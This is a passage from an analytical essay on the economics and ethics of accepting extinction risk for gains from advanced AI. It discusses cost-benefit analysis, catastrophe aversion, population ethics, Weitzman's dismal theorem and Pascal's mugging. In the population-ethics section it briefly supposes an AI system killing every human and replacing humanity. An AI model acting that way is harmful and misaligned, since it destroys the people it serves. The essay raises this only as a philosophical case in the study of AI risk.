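How people come to accept danger supports the claim that payments are a poor measure of a life's worth. Ackerman and Heinzerling point out that workers often know little about a job's hazards and have few other jobs to choose from. Anderson adds that someone may take dangerous work to feed a family, out of duty to their children rather than a low opinion of their own life. Sunstein mentions studies in which non-union workers received little or no extra pay for risk, and Black Americans received much less than white Americans, but these differences don't show that their lives are worth less.

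The claim about duties is harder to test. Kelman argues that an act can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits, and that putting a price on something can lower people's regard for it. Ackerman and Heinzerling give the example of bans on whaling, which rest on a widely shared ethical judgement rather than a survey of what households would pay to protect each whale. A ban on gambling with human extinction could rest on a similar judgement.

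Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every policy implies a tradeoff, even if no one states it. Posner used this idea in a method he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". The United States was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent biological terrorism, and he put the cost of the worst plausible attack at $1 quadrillion, including side effects. Dividing the spending by the cost gives an implied yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. If the actual probability is much higher, the government may be spending too little. Posner calls this only a clue, because spending more than $2 billion might not buy any more protection.

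Sunstein adds that precautions can be dangerous too, so refusing to weigh risks doesn't avoid them. Banning the insecticide DDT protected birds and people from the chemical, but in poor countries it also took away what seemed the most effective weapon against malaria. And according to studies that Ackerman and Heinzerling dispute, some American regulations save a life for $100,000 or less, while others cost tens of millions per life saved.

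This reply proves that governments cannot avoid choosing, but not that the prices implied by their choices are correct or that anyone believes in them. A parent who buys the second-safest car has not agreed to sell a fraction of a child's life. If different regulations imply prices of $100,000 and $50 million, at most one of those can be the value of a life. Officials could also save more people by moving money from the expensive regulation to the cheap one, and they can work this out by comparing how many lives each would save with the same money, without putting a price on a life.

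Critics who reject prices still need some way to choose. Ackerman and Heinzerling would look to the worst case and lean towards spending too much on protection, because they consider waste better than catastrophe. That advice is sensible when caution costs only money, but it gives much less guidance when caution could also kill people, for example by delaying medicines. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh accepts that economists' standard tools suit small changes better than enormous events, but thinks giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

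### Ranking outcomes without pricing them

It is sometimes possible to assess a risk of extinction rigorously without putting a price on lives. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied the probability of a collider disaster by the number of deaths, and argued that limits on the risk which sounded reassuring as probabilities were not reassuring as expected deaths. At Posner's guess of 1 in 10 million a year, with 6 billion people alive, the expected toll is 600 deaths a year. Few people would approve a physics laboratory that was certain to kill 600 people a year, whatever it taught us about the early universe. If a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as that, we can reject the collider without valuing a life at $50,000. Someone who thinks the probability is much lower can redo the calculation with their own figure.

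A gamble for higher incomes is harder to judge, because only one side of it involves deaths. Nearly everyone ranks a rich future above the present, and the present above extinction. That ranking isn't enough to decide whether to risk the present for the rich future. We also need to know how much better each outcome is than the one below it, which utility can measure without money. Suppose someone is indifferent between keeping today's life for certain and a gamble with a six-in-seven chance of unlimited wealth and a one-in-seven chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and unlimited wealth has a utility of 7, today's life must have a utility of 6.

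Broome, in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, notes that the "value" of a statistical life can mean either an amount of money or an amount of goodness. Models that use utility measure goodness, which avoids several problems with pricing. Nobody has to be able to pay for the loss, and people in poor countries need not count for less because they can pay less. Broome's 1978 paper shows that adding up money payments tacitly assumes an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good. Using goodness may also avoid the infinite cost of a death. Compensation has to be infinite only because money does a dead person no good, and the loss of wellbeing could in principle be finite. Broome doubted that anyone could work out its size and found it very odd to speak of the utility of the dead at all.

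The problem of several catastrophes remains unless a model includes all of them, and the main models by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner include only the danger from AI. Switching to utility also does not remove the need for wage data. Jones's figure of six years' consumption for a year of life relies on wages for dangerous jobs to show what life is worth. Any doubt about that evidence therefore applies to his figure and to the risks his planner accepts.

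Incommensurability also partly survives. The strict view is that *no* increase in wealth could justify *any* added risk of extinction. Models with ordinary finite utilities cannot represent this view, because in them every real improvement is worth some sufficiently small risk. But it would forbid almost any new technology, since hardly any is certain to add no risk. A milder version is more plausible, and Posner himself holds something close to it. According to Parson, Posner argues that people in rich countries gain so little wellbeing from further consumption that more wealth is unlikely to outweigh any accompanying increase in catastrophic risk. Economists can express this with a high γ.

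No value of γ can express the duties that Anderson and Kelman describe, because those duties concern what we may do to one another, not how good the result would be. Parson makes a related complaint about the collider. He thinks people disagree about it mainly because some want a society that puts prudence first and others want one that pursues knowledge boldly. He suspects the figures are so easy to change that people would mostly use them to justify a decision they had already made on those grounds.

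## Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths it involves?

Extinction may be worse than the sum of the deaths it involves, so even a correct value for one life would not be enough to determine how bad extinction would be. Jones's model assumes that extinction is no worse than that sum. Jones explains that the model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Only the total of the ordinary death rate and the extinction risk matters to each person in the model, so a world where 2% of people die each year is no better or worse for them than one with a 1% death rate and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones adds that treating the two kinds of risk differently could lower his cutoffs.

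### Ten people and a 10% risk

Suppose humanity consists of ten people, and each has a 10% chance of dying. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Two to nine die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks one person to die | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each person faces a separate risk | 35% | 39% | 26% | 1 in 10 billion |
| All ten live or die together | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

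Every row has an average of one death. If each of 8 billion people faced a separate 10% risk of death, 800 million would die, give or take 100,000, and about 7.2 billion would almost certainly survive. Under Jones's assumption, that outcome is as bad as a 10% chance that nobody survives.

Someone who thinks the shared risk is worse might object to so many people dying together, or to nobody being left. To tell these objections apart, suppose another ten people live safely on an island. The shared risk still kills ten people or none, but it can no longer cause extinction. Someone who objects just as strongly as before is objecting to people dying together, while someone whose objection mostly disappears was mainly concerned that nobody would be left.

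### Is it worse when people die together?

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define one risk as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but its possible death tolls are more spread out. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the less spread-out risk, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the more spread-out one.

One way to express these attitudes is to raise the number of deaths to some power and take the expected value of the result. With a power of 1, all three rows of the table score 1, so the clustering makes no difference. With a power of 2, the lottery scores 1, the separate risks score 1.9 and the shared risk scores 10, which makes the shared risk by far the worst. With a power of one half, the scores in the same order are 1, 0.79 and 0.32, and the shared risk is the best.

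Standard cost-benefit analysis counts only the expected number of deaths, so it ignores whether those deaths are clustered. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the leading economic models of climate change ignore clustering too, because they add up utilities.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent argues for catastrophe aversion, the view that losing N people is at least N times as bad for society as losing one. He compares this with buying insurance, where people pay extra to avoid a large loss. His case against the particle collider needs this premise, because without it a tiny chance of killing everyone might be less bad than the certain deaths of 600 people a year.

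### Sharing risk equally

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people must bear a total risk of 20%. If one person bears it all, there is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each bears an independent 10% risk, the chance of exactly one death falls to 18%, but there is now a 1% chance that both die, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%. Sharing the risk equally therefore makes the number of deaths more variable. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that this holds generally. Anyone who wants independent risks shared equally, and who judges the results by the number of deaths, must prefer the more catastrophic option.

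When people face this conflict, they often choose equality. Rheinberger and Treich describe a study in which 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses.

Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) note in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If an AI system or a runaway physics experiment killed everyone, the deaths would have a single cause. In the ten-person example, everyone has the same 10% risk in all three rows, including the lottery, where the death toll doesn't vary. A person can therefore want equal risks and still object to a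 chance of extinction.

Often nobody knows how the risks are connected. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, imagine a planner who can fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake, or partly protect all three. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one building collapses. If the planner partly protects all three, each has a one-in-three chance of collapse, so the expected number of collapses is still one. But depending on the ground beneath them, exactly one might be certain to collapse, or there might be a one-in-three chance of losing all three. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's setting, sharing protection more equally always makes the planner less certain about the total loss if the connections are unknown. Estimates of a person's own risk from AI are ambiguous in the same way. A 10% chance that AI kills any given person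 could mean that a tenth of humanity will certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

### Could a shared fate be fairer?

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that a shared risk can be better than separate ones because it doesn't leave some people dead while others live. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. This level is lower than the average if the outcome is unequal. He then takes the expected value of these levels.

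In the ten-person example, let a survivor score 1 and a dead person 0. Under one moderate degree of inequality aversion, an outcome in which nine of the ten survive is as good as one in which everyone scores 0.81, although the average score is 0.9. The lottery therefore scores 0.81, the separate risks about 0.82, and the shared risk 0.9. A planner who applied this rule to the whole world would prefer any chance of extinction below 19% to the certain death of a tenth of humanity.

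Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard that is certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody. He also argues that if everyone will share the same outcome, a planner should accept the risks each person would accept. Since Jones's gamble either makes everyone rich or kills everyone, Fleurbaey's rule does not change its cutoff.

He calls the opposite intuition an illusion and says it appeals to people only because they worry that a catastrophe in one generation will threaten the existence of the next. His framework rules this worry out because it assumes a fixed population that already includes any future generations that matter. But extinction changes how many people will ever live. His argument is therefore a good reply to the view that deaths are worse merely because they happen together, but it doesn't adequately answer concerns about what happens afterwards.

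### What people prefer

Most studies have found that people would rather have one large accident than several small ones with the same death toll. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show this preference, known as catastrophe acceptance, three show the opposite, catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one of these studies, 222 people compared a single accident on the London Underground that killed 25–30 people with separate accidents that killed the same number. Of these participants, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

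Surveys of whether people are catastrophe-averse give inconsistent results. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked 118 people whether one unidentified person in a group of 100 should die for certain, or whether all 100 should face separate 1-in-100 risks. One hundred of them preferred the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice because it rules out multiple deaths. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 out of 53 people chose the separate risks. Answers also depend on wording. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, most choose a gamble over a certain result if the question mentions deaths, but choose the certain result if it mentions lives saved.

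These studies are weak evidence about extinction because most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths and all leave survivors. Participants in one study of road accidents thought a planner was responsible for many small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance. That reasoning would hardly apply to a company that had knowingly risked extinction. A study of nuclear accidents, which are rarer and harder for individuals to control, did find catastrophe aversion.

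Rheinberger and Treich begin by explaining some of the disagreement with an example. The US president and vice president don't travel on the same plane, because the country needs one of them to survive. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, since this nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will mourn the others. Whether it is worse to die together depends on what survivors would do or suffer. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but also nobody to carry on what people have started.

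### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from 99% to 100% made by far the greater difference, because it would also prevent everything that could come later. Most people disagreed when psychologists tested a similar comparison.

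Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, usually because it would end human suffering or the damage people do to nature.

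Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, but extinction could still be worse than the sum of the deaths it involves, even for someone who attaches no importance to what comes afterwards. In other disasters, people can take comfort in knowing that their children or their country will survive. If everyone knew that nobody would survive, the last months could bring a despair that smaller disasters don't cause. Extinction without warning would not cause this despair.

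The views differ more clearly over an extinction that involves no early deaths. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies peacefully of old age. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that this would not be bad, and that nobody has a duty to keep humanity going. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

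### Do people who are never born count?

Sidgwick's judgement follows from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains. If the people who never exist because of extinction would have had good lives, their absence is a loss, because they would have added to the total. On a person-affecting view such as Narveson's, their absence isn't worse for anyone.

Jones's bet on unlimited wealth raises utility from 6 to 7 when γ = 2. If only people alive today count, the risk cutoff for taking the bet is one in seven, or 14%.

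Now suppose that 99 more generations of the same size would follow, each with equal weight. If the bet is their only chance of becoming rich, they stand to gain and lose in the same proportion as people today, and the cutoff is still 14%. But if ordinary growth would make them just as rich anyway, they have nothing to gain from the bet. Today's generation would be risking the lives of 100 generations to improve only its own, and the cutoff falls to 0.14%.

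The number of future people could be much larger. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion people would live over the next 10 million years if the population stayed constant and each person lived 100 years. If they would all be rich anyway, the cutoff is about 1 in 440,000. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could support at least 10^58 lives if most of them were simulated on computers. That would lower the cutoff to about 1 in 10^49.

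Yet the same 10^58 lives could justify almost any gamble. If humanity can create them only by building advanced AI, not building it also means losing them, and the total view recommends accepting nearly any risk short of certain extinction. The argument therefore supports caution only if a safer route leads to the same future, and the size of that future is no evidence that such a route exists. It is also doubtful that anyone should base the decision on such enormous numbers.

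The possibility of digital people also complicates what counts as human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that an AI system that killed every human being might itself count as humanity under that definition. If such systems had good lives, replacing us with them could increase total wellbeing. Someone who holds the total view and someone who wants human beings to survive may therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct but mean different things by it.

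On the total view, survival also has no value in itself. In a formula that Growiec and Prettner derive for the welfare of the whole population, the birth rate offsets the extinction risk. Suppose the population could either stay constant with no risk of extinction or grow by 1% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The expected number of people is the same in both cases. After 1,000 years, the growing population has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having survived, and if it has, it is about 22,000 times as large as today. If average wellbeing is the same, a planner who adds up expected wellbeing has no reason to prefer the safe option.

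The person-affecting view also has an awkward implication. A technology as important as advanced AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations almost everyone would owe their existence to it. Suppose the technology makes life better for people today but is certain to kill everyone in 200 years. If the victims' lives were good overall, a strict person-affecting view implies that building it was worse for nobody, since they would not have existed otherwise. Few people would accept that, and the victims' distance in time does not make it more acceptable, because they will be as real as we are.

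If outcomes are judged by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, instead of the total, it is uncertain whether extinction is bad at all. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that the answer can depend on how well people lived in the past, even thousands of years ago. Suppose the present generation has an average wellbeing of 6, and future people would have 5. If only these two groups counted, future people would lower the average, so preventing extinction would make things worse. But if 100 billion people lived in the past with an average wellbeing of 3, the average for everyone up to now is only about 3.2, and future people would raise it, so preventing extinction would make things better.

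### Losses other than future wellbeing

Some philosophers think extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves, even if we ignore the wellbeing of people who would never be born. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with us. People who love music usually want it to continue after they die, and not only for the sake of the listeners.

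Scheffler also argues that much of what we do now would lose its point if we knew humanity was about to end. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to old age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would become despondent and lose interest in projects such as medical research, even though their own lives would be no shorter. That harm can matter under a person-affecting view, because it happens to living people.

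Jones's models leave it out, and it could matter even if humanity survives. If AI remained dangerous for decades, people would have to live with the knowledge that humanity might end. In the bet above, unlimited wealth adds only one point of utility, so if this knowledge removed one point, people would gain nothing and should refuse any risk. But Scheffler's prediction may be too gloomy. People have lived with the danger of nuclear war since the 1950s, and most have gone on having children and planning for the future.

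Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable in itself, not only because of the good lives it contains. Someone might similarly value a language and want it to survive without caring whether it has one million speakers or two million. On Frick's view, we have reason to keep humanity going but no general reason to create as many happy people as possible, so his view doesn't rely on the enormous numbers that the total view does. It also supports Parfit's judgement about the two wars, since even 1% of humanity could preserve most of what is valuable about it. The refuges that did badly in Shulman and Thornley's analysis would look much better on Frick's view, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to preserve that value.

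*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against adding a value of this kind because it will inevitably lead to conflicts. For example, people might survive for a million years in misery. If survival is valuable enough in itself, we should bring that future about, even though everyone in it would wish we hadn't. Frick's defenders could reply that humanity has this value only while people's lives are worth living. That seems intuitively right to me, but it makes the value of survival depend on wellbeing again.

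### Who could complain?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks when causing or allowing extinction would wrong somebody. She uses contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born
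- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilization
- it would cause existing people pain or early death
- it would cause them psychological harm, such as despair.

Finneron-Burns argues that only harms to existing people can make extinction wrong, because people who are never born cannot object to anything and the loss of civilization does not in itself give any individual a complaint. On this view, killing everyone would be wrong, but extinction because people freely chose not to have children would not be, as long as it didn't harm anyone alive.

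Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns and Frick are too quick to dismiss people who might never exist. Drawing on Parfit's later work, they claim that existence can be good *for* a person even if it isn't *better* for them than never existing, since someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare. Possible people might then have some claim on us, though a weaker one than existing people have. If they do, a contractualist could count the first reason on the list.

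Contractualism can't be added to Jones's model by changing a number, because it compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. On this view, a small gain for each of 8 billion people can't outweigh one person's serious complaint. Most pro-extinctionists don't fit the model either. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, believes it would be better if humanity died out, but that doesn't commit him to accepting a higher risk. He accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and rejects one that kills them.

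### What each view does to the cutoff

The model can include other losses beyond the deaths themselves as an added penalty for extinction. The table applies these penalties to the same bet, with unlimited wealth and γ = 2.

| What counts | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Only the lives of people alive today | 14% |
| The same, but the loss of each life counts double if everyone dies | 7.7% |
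| Also humanity's survival, worth ten times all those lives | 1.5% |
| Also 99 later generations that can become rich only through the bet | 14% |
| Also 99 later generations that would become rich anyway | 0.14% |

The multipliers of two and ten are invented, and neither wage studies nor surveys could supply them reliably.

Leaving out the extra loss from extinction isn't neutral, because it sets the multiplier for humanity's survival to zero. An economist may have good reasons to do this, for instance that voters disagree about the value of future generations. But the resulting cutoff applies to people who care only about themselves and others alive today. Anyone who believes that extinction is a further loss should accept less risk, unless the gamble also offers future people something they could not otherwise have. Including future generations isn't neutral either. Jones's first model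 assumes that they share fully in the gain, so including them leaves the cutoff unchanged.

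## Does expected value break down when the stakes are enormous?

If 10^58 future lives are at stake, the total view can put the cutoff for a gamble at about 1 in 10^49. This cutoff comes from multiplying an enormous value by a tiny probability. Some philosophers and economists who trust expected utility for ordinary decisions doubt that it works at this scale. If it fails there, it might also be the wrong way to judge a 1% or 10% risk of extinction.

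### Why maximize expected utility?

The usual argument is about consistency. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles follow four rules must rank them by expected utility, for some utility function. In plain words, the rules are:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent.
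- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if two gambles have the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them depends only on the other circumstances.

Someone who breaks the second rule by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Independence is also hard to reject. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an asteroid will kill everyone next year whatever we do. If it hits, our decision about AI makes no difference, so we should decide as if it will miss.

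Continuity is more controversial when one of the outcomes is extinction. Let A be a slightly richer world, B the present and C extinction. Continuity then implies that some chance of extinction, perhaps an extremely small one, is worth taking to become slightly richer. People who think no amount of money could justify any added risk must reject continuity, but they would then have to give up much more than new technology. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and he puts the chance above 1 in 10^30. His comparison is a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, which helped to start the First World War.

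The proof does not require a particular utility function, so a planner with log utility and one who sees almost no value in further wealth can both follow all four rules.

### Gambles that end the game

Another argument for expected value is that over many bets, the average result is usually close to it. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, so the average gain is $20. Someone who makes 1,000 such bets will almost certainly win between $10,000 and $30,000. Insurers rely on the same principle. But this argument works only for people who can survive their losses and keep betting, which is impossible after extinction.

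Suppose a technology has a 98% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 2% chance of killing everyone. Taking the gamble raises the expected value of the future by 96%. After 35 such gambles, the expected value is about 17 billion times as high as at the start, but the chance that anyone is alive is only 49%. After 350 gambles, that chance is below 1 in 1,000, and the expected value is higher still. Almost all of that value comes from the unlikely case in which humanity survives every gamble.

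Häggström gives a similar warning about what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Faust parameter, the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If a company and its competitors all accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases.

This problem doesn't undermine the consistency argument, because that argument applies to a single choice. A ceiling on utility also limits the total risk from repeated gambles. In Jones's model with γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If every gamble has to raise expected utility, humanity must have at least a six-in-seven chance of surviving the whole series, however long it is. A fixed limit of 2% per release doesn't cap the total risk in this way, because it doesn't depend on how much utility each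 release would add.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected utility can also give absurd answers when nobody knows how variable the outcomes are. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls his proof of this the "dismal theorem". He asks how much consumption people should give up today to provide one extra unit, for certain, about two centuries from now. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, the extra unit has a marginal utility of C^(−γ). It is therefore worth a great deal if climate change has made people very poor. The argument has four steps:

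1. Write C as e^y, so that y is negative if consumption has fallen. With f(y) as the probability density of y and β as the discount factor, people should give up β ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy.
2. If y follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and researchers know its spread, large falls are so unlikely that this total is finite.
3. In reality, researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n, and allow for every value it might have. This turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. For very large falls, f(y) shrinks in proportion to |y|^−(n+k), where k represents what the researchers knew beforehand.
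4. As the falls get larger, e^(−γy) grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power of y. The total is therefore infinite.

The shape of the tail greatly affects how likely extreme events are. A fall of ten standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 10^23 if researchers know the spread, but about 1 in 1.3 million if they have to estimate it from ten observations. When the spread is estimated, a fall twice as large (measured by y) is roughly a thousand times less likely, but the marginal utility is squared. With more observations, the problem arises further out in the tail, but no finite number removes it.

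Taken literally, the result means that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman doesn't take it literally. He assumes that people die if consumption falls to some minimum, D, and gives death a utility of 0. To choose D, he extends the value of a statistical life to civilization as a whole. If λ is that value as a multiple of consumption, then

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

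He suggests that λ is about 100 for an ordinary statistical life. With γ = 2, this puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. For civilization, or for life on Earth, he tries a λ of 1,000, which puts D at about 0.1%.

The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer still rises without limit as λ rises. To avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up 33% of their consumption if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000. Weitzman's main point is that nobody knows how large λ should be. He concludes that in such cases a cost-benefit analysis may depend more on the assumed value of civilization than on the discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

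### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem needs two strong conditions, not just a fat tail. Utility has to fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption has to shrink more slowly than marginal utility grows.

He illustrates the first condition with an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility function, we should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be extremely expensive.

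To test the second condition, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the tail is too thin unless γ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold seems to be too high by one, because he estimates one tail exponent and uses it in a condition written for another. The corrected threshold is about 3, a value that Jones also tries, and for the very worst collapses in the data it is about 2.4. The historical evidence against the theorem is therefore weaker than Nordhaus suggests. It also comes entirely from countries that could trade with others or ask them for help.

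Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would be equally bad whatever we did, so they would give us no reason to choose one policy over another.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, focuses on utility. An extra dollar is worth a great deal to someone close to starving, but he sees no reason to call its value infinite. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 °C, but the chance of warming above 20 °C is 1.7% with the fat tail and less than 0.005% with the thin one.

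The table applies his formulas with γ = 2. It shows how much an extra dollar would be worth on average, compared with its value without warming, depending on where marginal utility stops rising.

| Fall in consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 11 | 9 |
| 91% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

The first two rows support Pindyck. Any limit removes the infinity, and with a low enough limit the thin tail gives the *stronger* case for preventing warming. The next two rows support Weitzman, who warned that removing the infinity would leave a large number whose size depends on an arbitrary limit. His values of D correspond to falls in consumption of about 99% and 99.9%, and moving from the first to the second makes the answer almost five times as large. Jones's function for γ = 2 belongs in the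 first row because its utility reaches zero, the same as death, when consumption has fallen by 86%.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas don't depend on an infinite loss. He had roughly estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10 °C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20 °C. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman had combined the underlying studies incorrectly and that the true chances were lower. But if Weitzman's figures were even roughly right, ordinary expected utility would justify strong action. Pindyck agrees that we should act against any "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" that we can reduce, whatever the shape of the tail.

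### Pascal's mugging

The dismal theorem concerns unlimited losses, but unlimited gains cause similar trouble. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) shows this with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic the next day to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, while the money in the wallet is worth one. Because Pascal maximizes expected utility and values every extra day equally, he hands over the wallet.

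Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. But to be safe from every mugger, he would have to lower the probability at least as fast as the reward grows, and he might have no evidence that justifies doing so. He could also reply that keeping the wallet has some tiny chance of earning an equally large reward from somebody else. This helps only if the two chances are equal, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they always were.

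Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery that supplies the pub is developing a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so humanity will die out unless Pascal buys him a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the rest of the story is true. But the Earth could support 10 quadrillion future lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, buying the pint saves a tenth of a life on average.

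The stranger then points out that Pascal faces the same problem when he chooses a shop. The road to one shop passes an embassy, where he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. A person who maximized expected utility in this way would have to choose shops, and everything else, mainly by their tiny effects on the chance of extinction. This is fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any certain ordinary good.

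### The devil's offers

Refusing to be fanatical also has unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years at a slightly lower probability.

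| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 6,900 | 10^6,900 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts them all has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

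- Recklessness: the last ticket can be better than the first, since a tiny chance of a large enough reward beats any certain good. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: at some point the person should refuse a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the reward.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Suppose each swap offered to Jones's planners multiplies everyone's consumption by ten and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner accepts three swaps and then stops, because a fourth would raise utility only from 6.999 to 6.9999. With log utility, the planner accepts 997 swaps, at a total risk of 63%. It stops there only because each swap multiplies consumption by the same amount. Its utility has no upper limit, so a large enough multiple would always lead it to accept another swap.

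### The cost of being reckless

Recklessness might be defensible, because people find it hard to imagine very large rewards and their intuitions may be unreliable. But it leads to worse problems than being mugged. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Any amount the player wins is finite, so the game is better than every one of its possible results, and the player would always want to exchange the winnings for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar problems arise for any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility.

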